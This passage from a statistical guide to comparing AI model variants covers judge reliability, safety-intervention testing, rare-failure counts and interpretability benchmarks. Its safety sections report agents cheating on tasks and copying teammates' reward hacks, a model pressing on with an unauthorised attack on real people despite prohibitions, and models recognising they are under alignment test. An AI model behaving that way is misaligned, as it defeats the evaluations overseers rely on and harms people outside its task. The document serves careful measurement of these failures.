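Six of the judges were current models. The other three were a deliberately weak model, an older one, and a second copy of one of the six, reached through a different provider. The weak and old judges make disagreement look worse than it would with a panel chosen today, so Anand treats the result from the six current judges as the main one.

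| Prompt set | Threshold with 30 prompts and one judge (from the nine-judge data) | Reliability limit, nine judges | Reliability limit, six current judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 0.63 points | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 0.58 points | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| Arena-Hard | 0.71 points | 0.79 | 0.92 |
| Selected prompts | 1.24 points | 0.75 | 0.93 |

Reliability is the variance between systems divided by the sum of that variance and *V*. The limit is the reliability a single judge drawn from the panel would reach with unlimited prompts. With the six current judges, three of the four sets pass the conventional standard of 0.8, and MT-Bench falls short at 0.798. Reaching 0.8 on MT-Bench with 30 prompts would require five current judges, compared with 25 drawn from the full panel.

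These limits are less relevant to two close variants, because reliability looks high when the systems differ a lot. Among ten current frontier models, differences between systems made up only 2.8% of the variance in MT-Bench scores. The threshold in points is more useful for comparing two neighbouring checkpoints.

The thresholds may be too high for close variants, though. The formula treats A and B as unrelated systems, but a judge biased toward A's style will probably be biased toward a near-copy of A too, and this shared bias cancels in the difference. If the judge's biases for the two variants have a correlation of 0.9, the system × judge part of the standard error falls to about a third. Anand didn't measure this correlation.

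The scoring instructions also matter. When Anand replaced the general 0–5 instructions with MT-Bench's own template, 1–10 scale and reference answers, the number of judges needed for a reliability of 0.8 fell from 18 to 3 on matched data. All three changed together, so it isn't clear which one helped.

### Choosing between two answers

In a smaller experiment, Anand compared 12 systems with a fixed baseline, GPT-4o mini, on 24 prompts. Four judges each chose the better answer in every pair twice in each presentation order, giving 4,608 verdicts.

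The judges agreed much more about which systems were good. The system × judge variance was 1.4% of the variance between systems, compared with 67% for MT-Bench scores with nine judges and 25% with the six current judges. The reliability limit for a single judge rose to 0.986.

The experiment was small, with complete results for only 11 systems and 19 prompts. The 95% interval for the limit ran from 0.934 to 1. The systems' win rates also ranged widely, from 10% to 87%, which makes high reliability easier to reach. Without the 2023 models, the limit was still 0.954 to 0.974, depending on the order of the answers.

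Anand concludes that one judge is enough for pairwise comparisons. This is reasonable for ranking systems that differ widely, but less so for close variants. By Anand's figures, with one judge, two systems' win rates against the baseline have to differ by 19.1 points to be significant with 30 prompts, and by 10.1 points with 500. Even with unlimited prompts, the threshold would be about 9 points because of the system × judge term. Adding a second judge lowers the 500-prompt threshold to 7.5 points. Asking judges to choose directly between A and B might do better, but the experiment didn't test this.

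A forced choice can also make a small difference look decisive. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, found that two OpenAI judges often picked a winner when their separate scores for the two answers were nearly equal. In addition, 13.6% of repeated verdicts disagreed with the majority. The study had only 29 tasks, so it could easily have missed small real differences in the scores, but letting the judge call a tie still makes sense.

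### The advantage of going first

In Anand's pairwise experiment, systems won 8.6 percentage points more often when their answer came first than when it came second. This advantage is larger than the median win-rate improvement in the published comparisons Anand collected. It varied between systems, with a standard deviation of 7.3 points and a maximum of 25, so subtracting a constant wouldn't correct for it.

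Order bias also varies between judges. Norman and colleagues tested 21 judges and found that the first answer's win rate differed from 50% by between 0.2 points (Gemini 2.5 Pro) and 19.2 points (Qwen 3 8B). Some judges favour the second answer. In *BayesJudge* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5's verdict depended on the order for 908 pairs of summaries, and it chose whichever summary came second in 794 of those pairs.

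Judging each pair of answers in both orders and averaging the verdicts stops order bias from favouring either variant. If the judge picks a different winner each time, the pair counts as a tie. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) reports such reversals in 55.4% of pairs across four open-weight judges. Random inconsistency can't explain a rate this high, because a judge that picks its preferred answer with probability *p* each time reverses with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), which is never more than 50%.

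Averaging doesn't recover the information lost in a reversal. *OSCAR* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) shows that for nearly equal answers, the judge's sensitivity to quality is multiplied by 1 − *D*², where *D* is how much more often it picks the first of two equally good answers than the second. If a judge picks the first 90% of the time, *D* is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 and the factor is 0.36. If B would win 55% of comparisons without this bias, it wins only 51.8% with it. Order-biased judges are therefore especially poor at comparing close variants, even in a balanced design.

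### Repeated judgments that weren't repeated

When Anand first asked the judges to score each answer again, 99.8% of the repeats were identical to the first responses, character for character. The software that passed requests to the judges had cached their earlier responses and was returning copies instead of having the answers graded again, which made the repeat variance appear to be zero. Anand found the fault because each response has an identifier, and the copies had the same identifiers as the originals.

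Identical verdicts alone don't prove that caching caused them, because a judge can be stable without it. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) ran judges ten times with a fixed version and a temperature of zero. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 0.13% of its Arena-Hard verdicts, while the least stable judge changed up to 9.7%. Checking the identifiers and full text of each response is a better test for caching.

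Stable verdicts can also be wrong in the same way every time. In Norman and colleagues' tests, the most repeatable judge, Qwen 3 8B, had the largest order bias.

Ayyagari recommends at least five reruns per judge, which helps measure how stable a judge is. But reruns are a poor way to make a comparison more precise. At every budget Anand examined, the best design called each judge once per answer and used the remaining calls for more prompts and judges.

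### A protocol for two close variants

For A and B on 500 prompts, a reasonable design is:

1. **Fix the set-up in advance.** Choose the prompts, judge versions, instructions and any reference answers before seeing results. Save one answer from each variant to every prompt, and remove the variants' names.
2. **Use at least two judge families.** Awuni and colleagues found that judges gave models from their own family 3.4 to 8.4 points more support than other judges did. This should mostly cancel if A and B belong to the same family, but it may not if only B trained on text from the judge's family. Running one judge through two providers adds almost nothing, since Anand's duplicate judge accounted for at most 5% of the disagreement found between different models.
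3. **Judge both orders.** Ask for A, B or a tie, and report how often each judge reverses. Two judges and two orders make 2,000 verdicts.
4. **Check the repeats.** Rerun about 50 prompts with caching turned off, and confirm that every response has a new identifier. As a null run, also give each judge some pairs of identical answers, as in *LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (2026). The judge should call these ties.
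5. **Analyse by prompt.** Score each verdict +1 for B, −1 for A and 0 for a tie. Average the four verdicts on each prompt, then apply the usual paired standard error to the 500 averages, not to the 2,000 separate verdicts.
6. **Report each judge separately.** The interval from step 5 covers the choice of prompts but not the choice of judges. In Anand's data, intervals that ignored the judges were too narrow by a factor of 1.3 to 2.8.

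The win rate also depends on whether A and B sampled their answers with common random numbers, so the tester should report that too.

Suppose B leads by 9 points with one judge and by 1 point with the other, and the standard error across prompts is 1.5 points. The average lead is 5 points, with an interval from about 2 to 8. This is good evidence that these two judges prefer B's answers on average, but weak evidence about what a third judge would prefer. Two judges are too few to estimate how much judges vary, so an interval based only on their two results would be 5 ± 51 points. Adding judges from other families would help more here than adding 500 prompts.

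Even a large panel can be wrong if its members share a bias. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine judges from seven model families a task with 100 human labels per item, and found that they were worth only about two independent judges because they tended to make the same mistakes. Anand's formula can't detect a shared bias, because its system × judge term measures only disagreement between judges. If every judge overrates long answers, they will all favor B when its answers are longer. The tester should compare the lengths of A's and B's answers, and have people judge a random sample of the pairs without knowing which variant wrote which answer.

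## Testing safety interventions and rare failures

A safety intervention is a change meant to make a model less likely to fail, for example by helping with a harmful request or cheating on a task. It could be extra training, a system prompt (standing instructions placed before the user's message) or a steering vector (a list of numbers added to the model's internal activity as it writes). Variant A is the model without the intervention and variant B is the model with it. Measuring the benefit is harder than comparing accuracy because an intervention can reduce failures just by damaging the model, and the worst failures may be too rare to count.

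### Changing only the intervention

Both variants should start from the same base model and get the same prompts, sampling settings, tools, time limits and grader. If the intervention is a system prompt or a steering vector, the variants also have identical weights, which makes coupled generation easy to try. Safety training produces a new model, so a claim about the training method needs several training runs.

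*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) used a matched design to test whether instructions can stop AI agents from cheating. The study ran 22 models on the same 23 cybersecurity tasks under three prompts. The cheating rate fell from 33.0% at baseline to 8.5% under the strictest prompt, which listed forbidden behaviour and warned that cheating meant automatic failure.

Four models cheated more when told not to, which Kouremetis calls a backfire effect. This part of the evidence is weaker because the 1,518 runs amount to one per model, task and prompt, which gives each model only 23 pairs. At least six tasks would have to change from honest to cheating for one model's rise to be significant in an exact test, even if none changed the other way. Small rises in a few of 22 models could easily be due to chance.

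The grader also has to count every kind of failure, not only the kind the intervention targets. The remaining cheating shifted away from web searches, so a grader that counted only web searches would have overstated the benefit.

### Adding a sham intervention

If a steering vector cuts harmful answers from 20% of prompts to 8%, it may have made the model more cautious, as intended. But steering strongly in almost any direction can garble a model's answers, which would also make them harmless.

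A sham condition separates these explanations. The tester adds a third variant with a random vector of the same length, applied at the same layer and the same positions in the text. If the random vector cuts harmful answers to 14%, then half of the 12-point fall could come from disturbing the model in any direction. To show that the steering vector's direction matters, the tester has to compare it with the sham, prompt by prompt.

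A single random vector might be unusually mild or disruptive, so it is better to use several. If the real vector works no differently from a random one, it has a 1 in 20 chance of producing the fewest harmful answers when compared with 19 random vectors. Extra prompts can't replace extra vectors, because each random vector is still a single draw however many prompts it is tested on.

A random vector is also a fairly weak sham because it may disturb the model less than a real vector of equal length. A model's internal activity varies a lot in some directions and very little in most others, and a random vector points mainly in directions where activity varies little. For a stricter test, the developer can shuffle the labels on the examples used to build the real vector, build a new vector from them in the same way, and rescale it to the real vector's length.

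Other interventions need different shams:

| Intervention | Sham | Explanation it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Steering vector | Vectors of equal length, random or built from shuffled labels | Any push of this size reduces harm |
| System prompt | Instructions of equal length on an unrelated subject | Any extra text changes the answers |
| Safety training | The same amount of training on ordinary examples | Any further training changes the answers |

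A comparison group can considerably change the estimated size of a real effect. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied agents that could see their teammates' earlier work. After seeing a teammate's cheat accepted, 70% of agents cheated on a new problem. Among agents that saw an empty record instead, 32% cheated, so exposure explains about 38 of the 70 percentage points.

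Vaid also ran experiments that changed only the label on a teammate's cheat. Nearly every agent copied a cheat labelled "accepted", and most still copied one labelled "rejected". Since nothing else changed, this is good evidence that the rejection label reduced copying a little, but not nearly enough to stop it.

### Measuring harm and lost usefulness separately

A model that refuses every request never gives a harmful answer, so the tester needs a second set of matched prompts containing harmless requests, including some that look harmful. Each set should have its own paired analysis, because a single combined score would depend on how many prompts of each kind the tester happened to include.

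Suppose that on 500 harmless prompts, B refuses 14 that A answers, and A refuses 6 that B answers. The intervention raises the refusal rate by 1.6 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −0.1 to 3.3. This increase isn't statistically significant, but the interval includes an increase of 3 points, so the result doesn't show that the intervention has no effect on usefulness.

A better approach is to decide in advance on the largest acceptable loss, then check whether the whole interval lies below it. With a limit of 2 points, a true loss of zero, and variants that differ on 4% of prompts, a test of about 785 prompts would pass this check 80% of the time.

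Honest solutions are a fairer measure of usefulness than the pass rate. In Kouremetis's baseline runs, models passed 41.5% of tasks on average but solved only 26.1% without cheating. An instruction that stopped all the cheating without reducing honest solutions could therefore lower the pass rate by about 15 points.

### Why rare failures are hard to compare

If A fails on 10 of 1,000 prompts and B fails on 5, an unpaired test gives a p-value of about 0.20, even though B fails half as often. Pairing helps most if B's five failures are all among A's ten. There are then five discordant pairs, all in B's favour, and the exact McNemar test gives a p-value of 2 × (1/2)⁵, or 0.0625.

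Even this very consistent result misses the 5% threshold. Six discordant pairs in the same direction would give a p-value of 0.031. So if A fails on five prompts or fewer, the exact test can't reach significance at that threshold even if B eliminates every failure.

The mid-p version, which Fagerland and colleagues recommend over the exact one, gives 0.031 for five pairs. The tester should choose a version before seeing the data, and if the conclusion depends on that choice, the evidence is weak.

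Failures may also move between prompts, because a model that fails once may succeed on the next attempt. The totals of 10 and 5 can then hide very different evidence:

| Prompts on which both variants fail | Only A fails | Only B fails | Exact paired p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 0.06 |
| 3 | 7 | 2 | 0.18 |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | 0.30 |

### How many prompts a safety test needs

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculated the power of eight widely used safety test suites to detect an intervention that halves a 1% failure rate. Power ranged from 14.9% for XSTest, which has 250 prompts, to 59.3% for a 2,100-question version of SafetyBench. AdvBench, with 520 prompts, had 22.6%.

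Reaching 80% power would take about 3,679 prompts per variant in a one-sided test, which looks only for a decrease in failures, and 4,670 in a two-sided test. The power percentages are also for one-sided tests. By the same formula, SafetyBench would have only about 47% power in a two-sided test.

These figures describe the suites' sizes and don't measure their quality. Kaur assumed the same failure rates for every suite, but acknowledges that the suites measure different things. For example, XSTest measures refusals of safe requests, while SafetyBench is a multiple-choice test of knowledge. At a failure rate of 8%, half of the suites had adequate power.

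Kaur's sample sizes also assume that the two variants' results are independent. In practice, both variants usually face the same prompts, so pairing could reduce the requirement. For failure rates of 1% and 0.5%, the variance of the paired difference on one prompt is

**V = 0.01 + 0.005 − 2 × P(both fail) − 0.005².**

The usual power formula then gives:

| Where the failures come from | P(both fail) | Prompts needed, one-sided | Prompts needed, two-sided |
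|---|---|---|---|
| Every prompt is equally risky | 0.005% | 3,679 | 4,670 |
| 2% of prompts are risky: A fails on them half the time, B a quarter of the time | 0.25% | 2,467 | 3,132 |
| A always fails on 1% of prompts, and B always fails on half of those | 0.5% | 1,230 | 1,562 |

At best, pairing cuts the requirement to about a third. (The bottom row involves so few failures that the normal approximation is rough, but an exact two-sided calculation gives a similar figure of about 1,580.) If every prompt is equally risky, pairing hardly reduces the variance, though the tester still needs to write only one set of prompts instead of two.

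In the best case, pairing would raise the power of a 2,100-question test to about 95%. A 520-prompt test would be too small even with pairing, because it would produce 2.6 discordant pairs on average and would reach the six needed for a significant result only about one time in 20.

Sometimes the developer can settle for showing that B's failure rate is below 1%, which takes far fewer prompts than showing that B is better than A. If the true rate were 1%, there would be less than a 5% chance of seeing no failures in 299 prompts. Kaur therefore distinguishes power, which concerns differences between models, from certification, which sets an upper limit on one model's failure rate.

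### Retesting known failures

Testers can also concentrate on prompts that are more likely to cause failures. If A fails on 20% of such prompts and B on 10%, about 200 prompts give 80% power even without a benefit from pairing. The result applies to these prompts, and the intervention may not halve failures on ordinary ones.

Testing only B on prompts where A failed can make a useless intervention look effective. Suppose every prompt has a 1% chance of causing a failure, with or without the intervention. A will fail on about 10 of 1,000 prompts. If the tester then runs only B on those 10, B will pass all of them about 90% of the time, and the intervention will appear to eliminate the failures. The tester can avoid this by generating new answers from both A and B on the selected prompts and excluding the answers used to select them.

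Grading errors also matter more when failures are rare. If the grader wrongly flags 1% of acceptable answers, A's measured failure rate rises from 1% to about 2% and B's from 0.5% to about 1.5%. With independent results, the number of prompts needed for 80% power in a two-sided test rises from 4,670 to about 11,000. People can remove most of these false alarms by reading the flagged answers without knowing which variant wrote them. Reading a sample of the unflagged answers can also reveal any failures the grader missed.

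### What counts as one observation

Safety tests often repeat the same prompt many times to catch rare failures, which makes it easy to overcount the evidence. Kaur discusses a test of Claude 2, an early Anthropic model, with 328 prompts and five answers to each. Four prompts (1.2%) produced at least one harmful answer. The rate per answer, which is what matters to users because they receive single answers, is missing. It could be anywhere from 0.2%, if each of those four prompts produced one harmful answer, to 1.2%, if every answer to them was harmful.

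The same problem arises when people search for weaknesses by hand. Kaur points out that an expert who sends a hundred messages, adapting each one to the last reply, has run one trial. In a paired version, each expert could test both variants in random order, and the tester would analyse one difference per expert. The random order matters because experts learn from their first attempt.

#### One incident, replayed many times

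In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute ran a hacking exercise in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports such actions in 9 of 43 runs. To study the most serious run, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues replayed it in a simulation with no internet access (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026).

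The model had been working from a written summary of its earlier steps. The researchers added random sets of up to 16 clarifications indicating that the target was a real person outside the exercise. They ran each model 25 times at each of nine levels, from no clarifications to all 16. With all 16, Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 runs. When the researchers also added a section that explicitly forbade the attack, it continued in 3 of 25 runs.

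Even an unpaired exact test of the change from 25 runs to 3 gives a p-value below one in a billion. The 16 clarifications also act as an informal sham control, because they changed the summary in many places without stopping the attack. An arbitrary edit therefore probably would not have stopped it.

But every run replays one moment from one incident. More runs provide more observations of that situation, but together they still count as only one observation of how Mythos 5 responds to prohibitions in general. The design also can't show the effect of any single fact, because the clarifications came in sets. Isolating one fact's effect would require pairs of summaries that differ only in that fact.

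The replay also shows why safety tests should measure behaviour. With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 more often than not labelled the attack harmful and out of scope when asked directly, but it continued the attack. A test based on its answers would have counted the clarifications as a success.

To support a broader claim, Järviniemi and colleagues used 100 simulated scenarios and ran each model two to five times on each. Mythos 5 reached the final stage of an unauthorised attack in 60% of runs, compared with 32% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The independent unit is the scenario. The standard error of Mythos 5's rate would be 2.2 points if all 500 of its runs were independent, and 4.9 points if repeats of a scenario always ended the same way. Even in the second case, the gap between the two models would be about four times its own standard error.

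The lowest rates are much harder to rank. Mythos 5.1 reached the final stage in one of 300 runs (0.3%), and Opus 5.5 in none of 300. If the runs were independent, zero failures would put Opus 5.5's rate below about 1% with 95% confidence. If the repeats added no information, the upper limit would be about 3%.

Comparisons on shared scenarios can still be biased. Opus 4.8 ran out of space for text in 153 of its 200 runs, so its 8% rate might have been higher with more room. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated. Later Anthropic models were much more likely than Mythos 5 to recognise that they were in an alignment test, and the researchers can't tell how much of the improvement comes from that recognition.

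#### Cheating rates from 25 scenarios

The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of tests by the AI security company Gray Swan, lists how often 20 models cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, GPT-6.2 Sol in 1.1%, Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the scenarios come from 11 simulated environments, with five repeats of each task variant.

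A claim about cheating in general rests on at most 25 independent observations per model, and perhaps closer to 11 if scenarios in the same environment elicit cheating in similar ways.

Astra's 0.8% could come from a single scenario in which it cheated a fifth of the time. The standard error would then be 0.8 points, as large as the rate, so the gap between Astra and Sol is far too small to rank them. Neon's 8.0% could come from always cheating in two scenarios and never in the other 23, or from cheating occasionally in many. In the first case, the standard error would be 5.5 points and the comparison with Astra would depend on those two scenarios. If Neon cheated more than Astra in at least six scenarios and less in none, the gap would be significant in an exact paired test.

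The largest gap, Astra's 62-point lead over Gemini 3.8 Flash, is clear regardless of such details. Faisal reports that Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated 62.8% of the time. Even if it always cheated in some scenarios and never in the rest, the standard error would be about 10 points, or about 15 if there were only 11 independent environments.

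## Comparing interpretability tools

Researchers use interpretability tools to try to explain a model's behaviour from its internal activity. A researcher with a new tool usually wants to show that it beats an older one, so here the variants A and B are the tools themselves.

Two common kinds of interpretability tools are sparse autoencoders and circuit discovery. At each layer, a language model represents every token as a long list of numbers, called its activations. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that learns to rebuild these activations by adding up a few "features" from a dictionary of thousands. Ideally, each feature stands for something recognisable, such as text in French.

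A circuit discovery tool searches for the connections inside a model that produce a particular behaviour. To score a connection, the tool runs the model on an input such as "The key", but gives that connection the value it would have on a counterfactual input, such as "The keys". If the model now gives "are" a higher probability than "is", the connection matters. The tool averages these scores over many inputs and keeps the highest-scoring connections as the circuit.

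### What the tools need to share

| What to share | What could otherwise favour one tool |
|---|---|
| Target model | The same behaviour may be easier to find in one model than in another |
| Layer | Some concepts may be easier to read from certain layers |
| Prompts | The behaviour may be more obvious on one tool's prompts |
| Counterfactual inputs | A different replacement can make different connections look important |
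| Training data | One tool may train on text that suits the test better |
| Compute | Longer training or more tuning can improve a tool whatever its design |

The tools should also have the same access, because the task is easier for a tool that can compare the target with an earlier copy of the same model.

### Noise in the tool and noise in its test

Suppose SAE A scores 0.78 on a benchmark and SAE B scores 0.80. Retraining A with a new seed would give somewhat different features and a different score, which is noise in the tool. Retesting the same copy of A might also change the score, because each run of the test uses newly drawn examples and newly trained classifiers, which is noise in the test. Rerunning the test many times averages out the noise in the test but not the noise in the tool.

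*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) measured the noise in SAEBench, the standard test suite for sparse autoencoders (SAEs), by running it five times on one fixed SAE. The sae-probes test trains simple classifiers on a few of the SAE's features, using 113 datasets. With five features, the score's standard deviation across runs was only 0.002, so two SAEs tested once each have to differ by about 0.008 to be distinguishable from noise. Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) removes features and checks whether this damages one classifier more than others. With 50 features removed, two SAEs have to differ by 0.083, which is nearly as large as the average score of 0.094.

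These thresholds apply when each SAE gets its own random draws. Giving both SAEs the same examples and classifier seeds might lower the thresholds. The thresholds also exclude random variation between SAEs built the same way, so a larger gap is evidence of a difference between two particular SAEs, not between two ways of building them.

Some tests are much noisier for single features than for averages. In automated interpretability tests, one language model describes what activates a feature, and another uses the description to predict where the feature will activate. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) varied the text corpus, the random draw of examples, the model that wrote the descriptions, and the wording of those descriptions. Together, these choices accounted for more of the variance in scores than the SAE's architecture did. On one test, the correlation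 between a feature's scores on different draws was about zero, and the ten best features on one draw had no reliable overlap with the ten best on another.

This is a serious problem for anyone choosing features to study. It matters less for comparing the average scores of two SAEs, because random variation from the draw should partly average out over the roughly 250 features in each experiment. But the corpus can shift the average itself. On the same test, the average score for one small model ranged from 0.567 to 0.705 across four corpora, so a comparison of two SAEs should use the same corpus for both.

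### Four autoencoders, three seeds and nine snapshots

To measure noise in the tool, Chanin trained four versions of one SAE design that differed in a single setting. Chanin trained each version once with each of the same three seeds and scored nine snapshots from every run, which gave 108 scores on each of 34 metrics.

Chanin then compared three variances: between the four variants' averages, between seeds of the same variant, and between snapshots of the same run. The table gives each as a share of their sum.

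| Metric | What it measures | Variant | Seed | Snapshot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean squared error | How closely the SAE rebuilds the activations | 39% | 0% | 61% |
| sae-probes, one feature | Classifier accuracy across 113 datasets | 27% | 8% | 65% |
| RAVEL disentangle | How cleanly an edit changes one fact and spares others | 25% | 26% | 49% |
| Automated interpretability | How well descriptions predict activations | 16% | 11% | 72% |
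| TPP, ten features | Whether removing features damages only the intended classifier | 10% | 13% | 77% |
| Spurious correlation removal (SCR), ten features | Whether removing features reduces a classifier's bias | 9% | 45% | 46% |
| Sparse probing, one feature | Classifier accuracy across five datasets | 5% | 71% | 24% |
| RAVEL cause | Whether an edit changes the intended fact | 2% | 17% | 81% |

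For 33 of the 34 metrics, seeds and snapshots together made up more than half of the total. Some of the snapshot share is real improvement during training, so the combined share slightly overstates the problem.

Chanin counts a variant share above 20% as reliable evidence, because noise alone would exceed it less than once in 1,000 tries. Seven metrics exceeded 20%: four measures of basic SAE quality (such as mean squared error), two versions of sae-probes, and RAVEL disentangle. Another 12 fell between 10% and 20%, which Chanin calls weak evidence.

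This threshold is too lenient for some metrics because it treats the nine snapshots of a run as independent, when they share a seed and a lucky seed can raise all nine. A better check uses the seed variance. Each variant's average covers three seeds, so seed luck alone would produce a variant share of about a third of the seed share. For SCR with 20 features, the seed share was 68%, so luck alone would give about 23%. The observed variant share was 15%, which is no evidence of a difference. For RAVEL disentangle, the same check gives a p-value of about 0.1. The sae-probes result with one feature passes the check, with a p-value below 0.01.

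A repeatable score can still measure the wrong thing. TPP with 500 features ranked the same variant first under all three seeds, but its scores fell as the SAEs trained. Chanin also trained 35 SAEs on synthetic activations built from known features. SCR with ten features scored a perfect SAE below 11 of the 35. With 500 features, SCR scores had a correlation of −0.64 with how well the SAEs recovered the true features.

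In another check, Chanin deliberately damaged an SAE by shuffling the part that turns features back into activations. Sparse probing never uses that part, so it couldn't detect the damage, and its score barely moved, from 0.858 to 0.857. The RAVEL disentangle score fell from 0.697 to 0.290.

Chanin recommends avoiding SCR and TPP and considers sae-probes the most reliable of the tests, though even it is poor at separating similar SAEs. Several kinds of evidence support the advice about TPP and SCR. The individual percentages are rough because they come from three seeds and one base model.

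### Features that change with the seed

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) examined the features themselves in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 SAEs on activations from GPT-2, an early language model. Every run used the same activations in the same order, so only the SAEs' initial weights differed.

Each feature corresponds to a direction in the space of activations. Gerasimov and colleagues counted two features as a match if the cosine similarity of their directions was at least 0.7, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. About 52% of features were stable, meaning they reappeared in at least 95% of runs, and about 10% were unstable, meaning they reappeared in 5% or fewer. Longer training reduced the unstable share, which levelled off at about 8%.

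The unstable features activated less often than the stable ones, and many responded to surface details such as punctuation or word fragments. Removing unstable features damaged the SAE's reconstruction much less than removing stable ones, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable features.

Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable features weren't just noise. The space covered by one SAE's unstable features also accounted well for the unstable features of others. This space has many dimensions, but a tabletop shows the same pattern in two. Any two non-parallel directions are enough to describe every point on a tabletop, so two SAEs might choose different pairs. Their individual features wouldn't match, even though both had found the same tabletop.

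A synthetic test showed that this explanation can work. Of 100 true features, 80 pointed in unrestricted directions and 20 lay in a single plane. The SAEs recovered the 80 almost perfectly across seeds, while features from the plane reappeared only about 25% of the time. The evidence from GPT-2 is less clear. Its unstable features had an effective dimension around 60% that of the whole space, so some overlap between runs would happen by chance.

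A count of matching features can therefore understate how much two SAEs have in common. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) suggests also reporting how many matched pairs pass a test based on the model's output, which checks the features' effects as well as their directions.

A comparison shouldn't rest on stability alone either. An older SAE design with a similar number of active features had fewer unstable features than the main design (0.3% versus 9.8%), but it also explained less of the variance in the activations (83% versus 89%). Measuring stability did reveal one failure that automated interpretability missed. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, most of the stable features disappeared, but feature descriptions could still get high scores.

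### Circuits that change with the data

*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2026) treats a circuit as an estimate from a sample of inputs. It studies edge attribution patching, a family of tools that quickly approximates the connection scores, on three small models and three simple language tasks.

They calculated exact scores for individual inputs in one model. A typical connection's score had a standard deviation of about half its mean. With the fast approximation, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean.

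They then reran the whole process on different data and measured the overlap between pairs of circuits as the number of connections in both divided by the number in at least one. The last column shows how many connections two circuits of 20 connections each would share at that overlap.

| What changed between runs | Average overlap | Connections shared, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs redrawn from one dataset, with repeats (100 bootstrap samples) | 0.561 | about 14 |
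| New datasets for the same task | 0.790 | about 18 |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.799 | about 18 |

Bootstrap resampling changed circuits more than new datasets did, which is odd because two resamples of one dataset should differ about as much as two new datasets of the same size. The bootstrap may therefore overstate how much a circuit would change on fresh data.

The tool's settings could matter even more. In one task, a Llama model had to name a year later than the one in the prompt. Changing how the tool averaged scores and replaced values turned a circuit of 28 connections into one of 10, with only three connections in common. Yet the two circuits disagreed with the full model on similar shares of inputs, 19% and 20%. A test based only on agreement would rate the two settings as about equal, even though they give very different explanations.

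On the other two tasks, this model's circuits disagreed with the full model on about 70% to 80% of inputs. Some of the instability therefore comes from circuits that don't reproduce the behaviour, and better circuits might vary less.

Méloux and colleagues recommend reporting the average overlap across at least 100 bootstrap samples, along with how much the circuit's error varies. They tentatively suggest 0.8 as the minimum overlap for calling a circuit stable. They also recommend testing other settings and counterfactual inputs. When they made counterfactuals by adding random noise to the input, the circuit depended on the amount of noise.

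To compare two circuit-discovery tools, the tester can run both on the same bootstrap samples and subtract one tool's error from the other's on each sample. High overlap between the circuits a tool returns on different samples shouldn't be the only goal, since a tool that always returned the same useless circuit would have an overlap of 1.

### Why one test model isn't enough

Researchers often test whether a tool can uncover hidden behaviour by training that behaviour into a model, so that they know the right answer. But there are many ways to train such a model, and the tools may do better on some of the resulting models than on others.

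Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, used seven training methods and two base models to make 61 test models with three harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food. They adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. They then applied four tools, including an activation oracle, which is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations.

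The training method greatly affected how easy a quirk was to find, and the ranking of the methods often changed with the tool, the quirk or the base model. The same method could make a quirk easy to find with one tool and hard to find with another. Retraining could also make a quirk harder to find with a particular tool. When the researchers trained new models on the outputs of the original test models, the oracle's average accuracy was 16.3%, compared with 41.1% on the originals.

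The four tools don't all use the same scale, so the study can't rank them directly. But such reversals imply that a ranking could change too. Suppose the tools' success rates were:

| Training method | Tool A | Tool B | B − A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method 1 | 60% | 40% | −20 points |
| Method 2 | 30% | 50% | +20 points |

A tester who used only method 1 would choose tool A, and more prompts would only make that tester more confident. Repeated grading has the same limit. Szablewski and colleagues' steering test produced 240 grades per model, from 16 rounds of generated text with five investigators per round and three graders per investigator, but all 240 grades describe one trained model.

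Changing only the order of the training data had little effect. This is encouraging, but the researchers tested it on one quirk, which the tools rarely found anyway. They recommend testing tools on models made in many different ways.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) gives more direct evidence because it measures all its tools on the same scale. The researchers trained 56 test models with 14 hidden behaviours, using two ways of instilling each behaviour and two ways of training the model not to confess. An AI agent investigated every model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools.

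On one group of models trained on documents describing the behaviour, tools that use the model's internals raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models trained on example conversations, they raised it only from 33.5% to 34.4%. This is suggestive, but random variation in the agent's runs could give the first gain a standard error of up to 3.6 points.

The contrast was larger for a tool that uses only the model's text, having the model continue many passages without the usual chat format. It succeeded 86.6% and 82.6% of the time on the two groups trained on documents, but its overall rate of 58.0% implies an average of about 31% on models trained on conversations.

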